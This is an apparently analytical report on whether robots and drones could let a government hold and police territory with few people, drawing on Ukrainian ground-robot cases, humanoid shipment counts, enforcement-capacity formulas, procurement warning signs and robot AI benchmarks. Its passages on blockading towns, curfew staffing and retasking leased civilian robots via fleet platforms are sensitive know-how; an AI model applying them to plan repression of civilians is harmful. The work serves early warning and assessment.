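The most cited case is a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, which covered a Ukrainian position for 45 days in 2025. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) gives the account of a spokesperson for Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Drones overhead watched a key intersection and reported Russian movement. Once they confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun. The spokesperson said no Russians broke through and no Ukrainians died.

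"Held" therefore meant that gunfire kept Russian soldiers from using the intersection. The robot did not have to check anyone's papers or let anyone through.

Nearly every published detail comes from the unit, its corps or the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid. In November 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* relayed an interview with the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, that DevDroid had already published. The corps released a video in December, and *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*, from the state news agency Ukrinform, repeated the corps' claim that the robot had held the position "instead of infantry". None of these accounts cites an independent witness.

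The reports also disagree. Washington Technology dates the mission to summer 2025. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* dates it to December, which cannot be right if the story was already out in November. The corps places the robot at one intersection, but Zinkevych told Business Insider that it moved between several positions when a command post asked for it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's gun wielding robot holds frontline solo for over a month* reports several failed Russian attempts to destroy the robot. *Ukraine Says Unmanned Gun Vehicle Held Front for 45 Days*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, quotes the unit as saying that the Russians never detected it.

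The most important disagreement for measurement is over how many hours the robot spent at its post. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it left every two days for servicing by a crew about 4 kilometres behind the line. This took four hours at first, and two after the soldiers bought spare batteries. A robot that is away for four hours in every 48 is present 92 per cent of the time. But Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, which draws on his interview with DevDroid, says the robot went forward each day and withdrew under cover each evening. If it spent 12 hours a day at the front, it was present half the time, and holding the position continuously would have taken two robots. The corps's statement that the robot went on duty for 45 consecutive days is consistent with both accounts.

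Later retellings have also exaggerated the robot's independence. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), credits an AI system with directly engaging the enemy. DevDroid says the robot's software can plan a route, but in the corps's account a person fired the gun.

### How many people it took

No published account gives the number of people who supported the robot. A rough estimate is six, assuming three operators took turns and three people serviced it. This leaves out drones and the command post because infantry would have relied on them too. According to Particle.news, the unit says the robot replaced three to six soldiers. If each soldier needed a relief, the position would have taken 6 to 12 people, so the residual human ratio is between 0.5 and 1.

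If the robot needed three drone pilots whom infantry would not have needed, the ratio rises to between 0.75 and 1.5. The shift lengths and crew sizes are guesses, but the result fits the view in RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. The robots do save lives, because an operator survives the loss of a robot.

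A ruler could choose remote operators for their loyalty, but would find it hard to replace any who refused. Zinkevych says recruits from civilian life need up to six weeks of training, and the corps's spokesperson warns that drone pilots cannot simply switch to ground robots.

### The assault by 28 armed robots

According to reports from early November 2026, the Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots, and no soldiers, against Russian positions near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) lists 18 robots with anti-tank grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives to detonate in the trenches.

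The attack failed, apparently because small Russian attack drones and aerial bombs stopped the robots. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes this explanation to Russian Telegram channels, which had an interest in reporting a victory. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won, but expects that a later attack might get through. 24 Kanal adds that terrain, vegetation and jamming interfere with radio control of ground robots, although it does not blame them for this defeat.

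Even if the robots had reached the trenches, they would have been poorly equipped to hold them. Eight would have blown themselves up, and 18 carried two launchers each. In an earlier robot assault, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade captured a position with ground robots and about 50 aerial drones, but people then went in to secure it, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*.

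The Third Army Corps had more success with Operation Vivaldi in September and October 2026, retaking more than 176 square kilometres near Lyman. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers had to ride in and hold the ground (Axe 2026, *Armored assaults aren't dead*). Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry.

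### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

Robots have made some people obey. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that uncrewed machines alone had taken a Russian position and forced soldiers to surrender. *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026) gives an account from Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the attack in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025. One explosive robot destroyed the entrance to a Russian shelter. As a second approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to show they would surrender. Aerial drones led two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position, where soldiers took them prisoner. Infantry waiting 5 kilometres away then occupied the shelter without firing.

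The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a similar case near Lyman in January 2026, when three Russians surrendered to a ground robot. It also reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that uncrewed systems led more than 100 Russian soldiers to surrender over the winter.

These cases show that a remotely operated machine can get soldiers to surrender and start walking, though soldiers still had to take custody of the two prisoners. They are little help in estimating the compliance rate, because nobody has published how many soldiers had a chance to surrender and refused. The men in the shelter also faced a bomb at the door, while a resident who refuses to open a car boot at a checkpoint usually expects a much milder response. A ruler who threatened to kill everyone who refused would soon be using the machines for massacre.

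### Claims about needing fewer infantry

According to the Lowy Institute, Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. Zinkevych described the first goal more narrowly to Melkozerova, as replacing up to 30 per cent of personnel in the most difficult sectors.

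Both are forecasts or goals, and the corps does not appear to have published a count of its infantry before and after. Such a count would also have to include people who change jobs. Suppose robots replace some of a brigade's 1,000 infantry, and half of those replaced become operators and mechanics.

| Cut in infantry | Infantry left | New operators and mechanics | Total people | Real reduction |
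|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| 80% | 200 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Claims that robots have already replaced soldiers need the same care. 24 Kanal reports that robots replaced about 6,000 infantry during Operation Vivaldi, but does not explain how that number was calculated. It also reports Zinkevych's claim that robots did up to 80 per cent of the logistics and 90 per cent of the evacuation of wounded.

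Counting trips as soldiers could inflate such a number. The Lowy Institute equates the 200 tonnes that one brigade's robots moved in a month with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each, but this is the number of trips. If each soldier could make the trip every other day, about 670 soldiers could have moved the load. If the 6,000 also counts trips, it may represent only about 400 soldiers at the same rate.

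Biletskyi's 80 per cent could still prove right for trenches, but an occupier has to enter buildings all the time, and the Lowy Institute lists clearing urban buildings among the jobs for which Ukraine still needs soldiers. Zinkevych told Melkozerova that the aim is to make infantry an elite, specialised force for the tasks that robots cannot do, and that people are still the basis of the army. If such a force were also smaller, a ruler would need fewer people but would find it harder to do without any who refused.

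### What an occupier does every day

The daily work of occupation looks more like policing than combat. In *Challenges of Developing Host Nation Police Capacity*, Wither, a retired British Army officer, lists riot control, checkpoints, curfews, criminal investigation and gathering information among the jobs of police where foreign forces are trying to restore order. He argues that paramilitary police are usually better suited than soldiers to crowd control, checkpoints and curfews because they are trained in public order and the use of limited force.

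There appears to be no public report of a machine doing any of the following tasks in full without soldiers or police present or on call.

| Task | What machines have done or could do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Close a road with gunfire | Search vehicles and deal with drivers who refuse |
| Identity checks | Match faces and number plates | Make an unwilling person stop |
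| Curfews | Find people outdoors and order them home | Remove those who stay |
| House searches | Enter and film rooms | Search cupboards and control the occupants |
| Detention | Lead prisoners to soldiers | Guard, feed and treat them |
| Protecting collaborators | Watch their homes | Stop an attacker |
| Gathering information | Record movements and receive tips | Win the trust of people who are afraid to talk |

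Protecting collaborators is easy to overlook. Wither notes that opponents of a new order first attack local police and often their families. In a district with 200 local officers and officials, posting one guard at each home around the clock would take 960 people, at 4.8 per post. Cameras could watch all 200 homes with far fewer staff, but an attack may be over before anyone arrives, and families also leave home to work and shop.

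Information from residents is also hard to replace. A neighbour may know why someone visited a house, when a camera can record only the visit. In a 2006 survey that Wither cites, 75 per cent of Iraqis did not trust the police enough to tip them off about insurgents. An anonymous phone line run by software might help people who fear corrupt officers, but it would not win over those who want the occupier to leave.

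### Measuring control of an inhabited district

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Area per human | Square kilometres ÷ everyone who works to control them |
| Inhabitants per human | Inhabitants ÷ everyone who works to control them |
| Days without human entry | Consecutive days on which no soldier, officer or repairer enters |
| Incidents resolved | Incidents settled without sending a person ÷ all incidents |
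| Forbidden movement stopped | Forbidden journeys stopped ÷ forbidden journeys attempted |
| Permitted movement completed | Permitted journeys completed ÷ permitted journeys attempted |
| Performance without cooperation | All of the above while residents refuse to cooperate |

"Everyone" includes operators, drone crews and repairers outside the district. Area per human is useful for a border or a desert but misleading for a city, because it is highest where nobody lives. Inhabitants per human is the inverse of force density. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 people, each enforcer covers 50 inhabitants, so a district of 100,000 needs 2,000 enforcers. If machines let 400 people do the same work, each covers 250 inhabitants.

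The measures of forbidden and permitted movement should be considered together. If the corps's account is right, the 45-day robot stopped all forbidden movement through its intersection. It can't be scored on permitted movement, because there is no sign that anyone had permission to pass.

The number of days without human entry can rise because machines work well or because a government has lost control. Wither reports that in summer 2005 the British army handed urban security in Iraq's Maysan province to local police who could not keep order, and that militias grew as a result. The number of days without British soldiers on the streets might have risen while control was collapsing. An assessor should therefore also check whether residents still obey the government's rules.

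The share of incidents resolved can also mislead, because residents who distrust the authorities may stop reporting them. Independent surveys of residents could reveal crimes and threats missing from the official count.

Performance matters most when residents don't cooperate, and a quiet month provides little evidence of how well the machines would do then. In a hypothetical curfew in a district of 100,000, 20 people are outdoors on an ordinary night. Drones order them home, and 15 obey. If each pair of officers handles one person an hour for eight hours, two pairs can deal with the other five. During a mass protest, 5,000 people go out. Even if the compliance rate stays at 75 per cent, 1,250 remain, and removing them in one night would take about 157 pairs, or 314 officers. The rate would probably fall during the protest, as people saw how many others were staying out.

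Evaluators could measure how well robots and drones hold territory by running an exercise in a training village with paid residents, some of whom are secretly told to give false names, ignore the curfew or block the machines' path. The exercise should last weeks, so that residents have time to learn what the machines cannot do.

Denial alone would be enough for some rulers. A government that had lost control of a rebellious town could close the surrounding roads and wait for food to run short. Machines like the 45-day robot are much closer to being able to blockade a town than to run one, although their operators would have to be willing to fire on civilians. If the town gave in, the government would still need people to govern it.

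## Turning production figures into enforcement capacity

A test of guarding or crowd control shows what one machine can do, but a ruler would need thousands. Production figures could indicate how many exist, but market researchers disagree even on the basic count of humanoid robots, which have a torso and two arms on legs or wheels.

### Why counts of humanoid robots disagree

The research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) has the lowest estimate of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, at about 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC, another market research firm, counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

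| Counter | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | 5,000–6,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree, one of the two largest makers. Its total is higher because it counts about twice as many robots from the smaller companies as the other two research firms do.

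Part of the reason may be that companies and analysts count wheeled robots differently. Unitree excludes two-armed robots on wheels from its own figures, according to BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race* (2026), and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts wheeled humanoids in a separate category. But Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, which also makes a two-armed robot on wheels, so the treatment of wheeled robots can't be the whole explanation.

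Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that an alliance of Chinese robot companies and users put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a second body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, put them at more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total. That would make the world total about 41,000, more than twice SAG's estimate.

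*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the committee did not disclose how it counted. An earlier report, which also did not disclose its method, put China's figure at about 14,400 for all of 2025. Some of the large increase between the two figures may come only from a change of method, so growth rates are more reliable when both figures come from the same source.

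Companies also count robots at different stages, from orders and production capacity to completed sales. Unitree's listing prospectus shows that in 2025 it built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked the sale of 5,215, because some customers had not yet accepted their robots. In January the company had put its 2025 output at over 6,500. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, could build more than 6,000 a year by the end of 2025 but had sold 1,079 full-size humanoids. Tarre (2026), in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, reports IDC's estimate that cumulative orders had passed 35,000 when about 18,000 robots had shipped in 2025.

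Some figures do agree. AgiBot told Global Times that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). IDC's estimate for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,500. This agreement is weaker evidence if the analysts got their numbers from AgiBot.

The newest total comes from Counterpoint, which counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

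### Who makes them, who buys them and what for

Published figures for China's share of humanoid robot shipments in the first half run from 77.9 to 97 per cent, mostly because some count robots bought by Chinese customers and others count robots made by Chinese companies. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC's 77.9 per cent as robots that China "shipped", which sounds like production, but Koetsier makes clear that it is the share Chinese customers bought, and that Chinese companies made 95 per cent. SAG puts the share bought at more than 85 per cent and the share made at more than 97 per cent. On IDC's figures, at least 4,000 Chinese-made humanoids went abroad in six months.

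An assessor needs the buyers' share to estimate what China's government could use. The makers' share matters more for other governments, because almost all of them would depend on Chinese companies for spare parts and software.

Most buyers so far want the robots for shows, teaching and research. IDC estimates that about 69 per cent of shipments go to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier. Counterpoint finds that more than 60 per cent are used in entertainment, research and data production (using robots to record movements for training AI). Another 19 per cent guide or serve customers, 13 per cent work in manufacturing and 5 per cent in warehouses and logistics.

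SAG seems to contradict both, putting over 70 per cent in "industrial and commercial" uses. That share may include robots the others count as entertainment, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance is arguably commercial.

None of these breakdowns has a category for police or guards. In Counterpoint's, uses it doesn't name account for less than 3 per cent of shipments, or fewer than 700 robots. Some guard robots could be counted under "service and guidance", but a large police fleet would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

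Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, amusement parks and public transport. Infox.ru reports that AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong parks by the end of the year, while most factory and warehouse projects are still experiments. Park robots already work among strangers, although only paying visitors, so they are more relevant to policing than dancing robots are.

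### Drones that fly once and drones that come back

Drone totals are hundreds of times larger. In July 2026, President Zelenskyy said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. In РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates this year's FPV output at 8 to 9 million. Long-range attack drones, which also fly once, add about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports a plan to more than triple that. This leaves perhaps 1 or 2 million drones of other kinds, including reconnaissance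 drones and bombers that come back, but that figure is very rough because it depends on subtracting Firsov's estimate from a president's round number.

Ukraine's defence ministry measures drone procurement. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that drone orders by the ministry's purchasing agency were 5.5 times those in the same months of 2025, while deliveries grew "almost 3.7 times". If deliveries were 3.7 times the earlier level, they rose by 270 per cent, not the headline's 370. Deliveries could also grow faster than production if the agency is taking over purchases that volunteers and army units used to make.

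Most published figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. In January Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин (2026), in *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). That is only 365,000 a year, so he probably meant larger attack drones rather than FPVs. In September Zelenskyy cited captured plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they strike (Fratsyvir (2026), in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Both figures describe plans rather than actual output, and nearly all of these weapons would fly only once.

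The United States makes far fewer military drones. In November 2025 its army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted to buy at least a million over the next two to three years. There seems to be no comparable total for China, whose companies, led by DJI, make most of the world's civilian drones. Civilian drones are reusable, so a million of them would be more useful to a police force than several million single-use FPVs.

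Armies use up attack drones like ammunition. Ten million a year is a rate of use, so most of the drones no longer exist at the end of the year. An FPV drone without explosives can land and fly again, so the same factory could supply a reusable fleet, but watching a street all day would require different batteries, cameras and charging stations. An assessor should leave single-use drones out of any count of posts and assess them separately as a means of killing.

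### From units shipped to posts covered

For machines that last, a simple formula turns shipments into enforcement capacity.

posts covered = units shipped × share still working × share suited to the task × availability ÷ machines per post

Availability here means the share of working machines that are fit for duty on a given day and not in a workshop. Charging time belongs in the last term, the staffing factor for machines, and including it in availability as well would count it twice.

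The two versions below use Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 humanoids. The task is to watch a post around the clock and warn people; the robots don't have to stop anyone.

| Step | Low assumption | Result | High assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | – | 38,000 | – | 38,000 |
| Still working | 60% | 22,800 | 95% | 36,100 |
| Suited to the task | 5% | 1,140 | 37% | 13,357 |
| Available today | 50% | 570 | 90% | 12,021 |
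| Machines per post | 6 | 95 posts | 2.4 | 5,009 posts |

Two of the high assumptions have some basis. The 37 per cent is Counterpoint's combined share for service, manufacturing and logistics. The 2.4 is based on ten hours of work a day, because Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that AgiBot's shop guides in ASDA stores work more than that. The other figures are guesses. The 5 per cent is the share of robots that might be able to work outdoors among strangers without an attendant, and the 6 is based on four hours of work a day.

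Size alone would rule out many robots for some jobs. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). IDC's threshold for full-size is 1.5 metres, according to 张's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. A shorter robot can watch a door, but an adult could probably push it aside.

The high result is more than 50 times the low one. Replacing Counterpoint's first-half count with the committee's would nearly double the result. The disagreement over shipments therefore matters much less than the share of robots suited to the task, which alone accounts for a sevenfold difference. An assessor with a limited budget would do better to test 20 robots than to buy another market report.

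At 4.8 officers per post, the worldwide fleet would do as much watching as about 450 to 24,000 officers. If 78 per cent of the robots are in China, they would cover 74 to 3,900 posts there. In the earlier example of a city of three million, guarding buildings took 6,000 people, which is about 1,250 posts. If every humanoid sold in China this year were sent to that city, they would do about 6 per cent of the watching needed on the low assumptions and three times the amount needed on the high ones.

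On present evidence, no humanoid robots are suited to making arrests, so they could fill none of the posts that require it, whether the world has 38,000 of them or 38 million.

### Whether a robotic workforce is automatically an army

Very few of these robots belong to a police force or an army, so the calculation assumes that a government could take them over. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026), by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, argues that this would be easy because new software can retrain a robot, so a workforce of millions could "pivot to security and military roles in an afternoon". By "army", however, RethinkX means only the capacity for one. It grants that combat would still require weapons, tougher machines and secure command, and that taking privately owned robots raises legal questions.

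Its historical comparison is to the American car factories that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. This is good evidence that factories can be converted, but the cars already on the road did not become tanks, and the claim about a robot workforce concerns machines that already exist.

Batteries are a smaller obstacle than they seem. IDC describes humanoids with batteries that a crew can swap without shutting the robot down. If a battery lasts two hours, a thousand posts running around the clock would need 12,000 swaps a day. At two minutes each, 50 people working eight-hour shifts could do them. The government would also need spare batteries, chargers and a power supply that protesters or striking workers could not cut. Robots at road junctions would not have these nearby, as warehouse robots do.

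Ruggedness is harder to acquire, because a software update cannot waterproof a joint or help a light robot stay upright when someone shoves it. Shops and factories have flat floors, a roof and people who want the robot to succeed. Outdoor performance is improving, and some robots in Beijing's half marathon in April 2026 ran faster than people. But only 38 per cent of teams used fully autonomous navigation, and each team had prepared its robot for one known course.

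Manufacturers could prevent some retasking with software locks, which make a robot run only software carrying the company's digital signature. Merely forbidding military use is much weaker. RethinkX notes that several armies have modified Unitree's four-legged robots, although the company says it did not authorise this and does not support lethal use. A software lock would hinder thieves, rebels and foreign armies, but it would do little against the manufacturer's own government, which could order the company to sign an update.

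Repairs depend on people who know the machines, and most of these people work for the manufacturers. Many customers now lease robots, and 张 reports that AgiBot's leases include remote maintenance. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that special platforms will manage leased fleets. Such a platform would probably record where every robot was and whether it worked, so a government that controlled it could find working robots without searching schools and shops one by one.

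Dispersed ownership otherwise makes a quick takeover harder. Thousands of laboratories, schools and shops would each have to hand over a few robots, and some would refuse or hide them. Taking robots from factories would also stop the work they were doing, so a long mobilisation would harm the ruler more if the economy depended heavily on them.

"Automatically" is therefore wrong for arrests, searches and fighting. RethinkX's own examples of armed robots, including a US Marine Corps test and a Chinese exercise in Cambodia, involve four-legged machines that armies had already fitted with weapons, not robots reassigned from warehouses. The claim is much more plausible for watching and warning. A robot park guide that already talks to visitors could tell people to go home during a curfew, and that change might take just an afternoon.

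A drill could measure this. Without warning, a government agency would ask the owners of 1,000 robots to lend them for guard duty at closed sites.

retasking rate = robots working unaided at their posts after 72 hours ÷ robots called up

Nobody appears to have published such a figure. The drill should also record how many people moved, reprogrammed and charged the robots, because an afternoon's work could require five technicians or 5,000.

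### Purchases that are better evidence than totals

A government preparing to use machines on its own population would have to buy things that a theme park does not need.

| Purchase | What it could mean | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of one model for an interior ministry | Routine use, no longer a trial | Inspecting tunnels and hazardous sites |
| Gas, ink or other less-lethal fittings for machines | Use against people | A few units for armed sieges |
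| Depots with chargers, spare batteries and parts | Work around the clock, for months | Looking after a civilian fleet |
| Courses for hundreds of operators | Several shifts of remote control | High staff turnover |
| Leases that let the state take control in an emergency | Retasking of civilian robots | Disaster relief |
| Fewer new guards at sites with machines | Replacement | Budget cuts |

Any one of these usually has an innocent explanation, but several together, for the same sites and from the same ministry, would be hard to explain as inspection equipment.

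Quantities also help the assessor estimate capacity. A hundred robots with one battery each can work for only a few hours, while a hundred robots with four batteries each and a repair shop can keep going for weeks. The planned American purchase of Spot robots for immigration enforcement would buy only about 13, so the assessor should record it as a trial. Haryana has trained only 23 drone officers, but the state had already used drones to drop tear gas on protesters, so the assessor should watch whether the next course is many times larger.

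There appears to be no public record of an interior ministry ordering thousands of humanoid robots. This is only moderately reassuring, because governments can keep police budgets secret or buy through a state-owned company. Robot depots are harder to hide than contracts because they need land, staff and a large electricity connection.

### Cost per hour and the rate of growth

The purchase price says little about what a robot costs to use. A more useful figure is

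cost per post-hour = price ÷ hours worked in its lifetime + repairs and power per hour + wages of the people attending it per hour

IDC's average robot price was just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. In a favourable case, with invented figures, a robot works 3,000 hours a year for three years, repairs and power cost $6,000 a year, and one attendant minds ten robots. In an unfavourable case, the robot needs an attendant the whole time and wears out after 1,000 hours of work. The Virginia prison figures imply roughly 1.5 paid hours for each hour on post, so an officer or attendant who earns $30 an hour costs about $45 per hour on post.

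| | Robot | Repairs and power | Attendants | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | $3.33 | $2.00 | $4.50 | about $10 |
| Unfavourable | $30.00 | $6.00 | $45.00 | $81 |
| Officer | – | – | – | $45 |

Halving both the price and the repair bill would cut the unfavourable total only to $63, which is still more than an officer costs. New York's mayor advertised the Times Square subway robot at about $9 an hour, but that figure excluded the cost of the police officer who accompanied it.

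Prices may not be falling as fast as they seem. Koetsier reports that IDC's average robot price dropped from about $37,000 to $30,000 in a year. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, give an average of only about $24,000. Unless IDC has revised its counts, the average fell in late 2025 and then rose again, probably because the mix of small and full-size robots changed. An assessor should follow the price of one model instead of the average.

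A ruler who fears a mutiny might pay $81 an hour for a robot guard because it cannot join one. Cost limits the size of the civilian fleet more, since shops and factories will not buy thousands of robots that cost more than human staff.

That fleet is growing quickly. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is about 45 per cent above its quarterly average for the first half, a pace that would multiply shipments by roughly 2.7 in a year. First-half shipments had nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, so growth may be slowing, though one quarter is weak evidence. Forecasts for 2030 are less consistent than the counts. Between April and September, IDC raised its forecast for that year from 510,000 shipments to more than 750,000, while SAG expects 500,000.

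Under the assumptions used for the 38,000, shipments of 750,000 would cover between about 1,900 and 99,000 posts. The actual number of posts covered could grow faster than shipments, because better software might let robots already in use do new tasks. If an update raised the share of suitable robots from 5 to 10 per cent, the low estimate would double without any more shipments.

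## Robot AI models and benchmarks as early signs

Whether a software update could make many more robots fit for guard duty depends largely on progress in robot foundation models, which are large AI models that learn to control many kinds of robots on many tasks. Developers publish test scores for these models long before a robot does the job anywhere, so the scores could be an early sign. The scores are more useful to an assessor when the tests closely resemble enforcement, but most tests involve household objects.

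### How a robot foundation model works

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a typical design, which Google DeepMind released in July. In one example, somebody asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. A vision-language model, the kind of AI that can answer questions about a photograph, uses the camera images and the request to plan the steps: walk to the table, pick up the can, and carry it to the shelves. For each step, an action model turns the instruction and the latest images into joint movements. The planning model tracks progress and can retry a failed step. Jobs can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

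The action model learns largely from demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train the model on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Developers can add videos of people doing similar work, which are plentiful but do not record the joint positions a robot needs. They also use simulation. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on 10 November, another Google model simulated real scenes and generated thousands of practice runs, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

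After this general training, a model needs much less data for each new robot. Parada reports that fewer than 200 examples are typically enough to adapt the smallest version to a new two-armed robot. A government that wanted robots to lift a barrier or open car boots might therefore need only a few days of demonstrations. Arrests would be harder to teach this way, because somebody would have to struggle with the robot in a different way in every demonstration.

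General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes in September. After five attempts, it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. Success depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that one such combination, of GPT-6 Astra and the robot model π0.5, succeeded 48 per cent of the time on part of the RoboDojo benchmark.

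Someone assessing only robotics companies would have missed this. The largest language models also run in data centres, so a government that cut off the internet during an uprising, as many have done, might disable its own robots. The smallest Gemini Robotics model avoids this problem by running on the robot itself.

### The latest scores

Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots successfully sorted loose metal brackets 96 per cent of the time at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. This is one of the highest recent success rates, but the figure is Google DeepMind's own, and the project is still a proof of concept. A planning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robots' hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak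 Resistance* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive says the robots needed a few weeks of extra training and did only slightly worse on the real production line than before.

None of these reports gives the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how precise the success rates are. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to nearly 100 per cent, compared with probably 95 to 97 per cent if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

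Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, and its success rates varied widely. 智东西 lists 100 per cent for picking up pastries with tongs, 93 for closing a toolbox, 70 for untying a ribbon and 40 for folding trousers. Scores from different releases are hard to compare. For sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, the November model scored 52 per cent and the earlier baseline model scored zero. Yet humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the July model 32 per cent on a dustpan task. Either the baseline was older than the July model or the two tests differed, so the change from 32 to 52 is not a reliable measure of progress.

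Independent tests give lower figures. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes.

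The same model scored 41.2 per cent on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF that uses real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) explains that the robots attempted each of 16 tasks 30 times, and that people labelled failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra had scored 19.6 per cent two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous valid attempts. The gap between 61 and 41 per cent is a reason not to read simulated scores as forecasts for real machines, although it does not measure the difference between simulation and reality, because the robots and tasks were different.

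Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. The firm has followed five of them since January 2025. On those five, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

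Playground also reports that relative capability rose more than ninefold in those three months. This index is based on the odds that the leading system would beat an older model, π0, so a robot could score very highly and still fail at the task. The 43 per cent figure is more useful to an assessor. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

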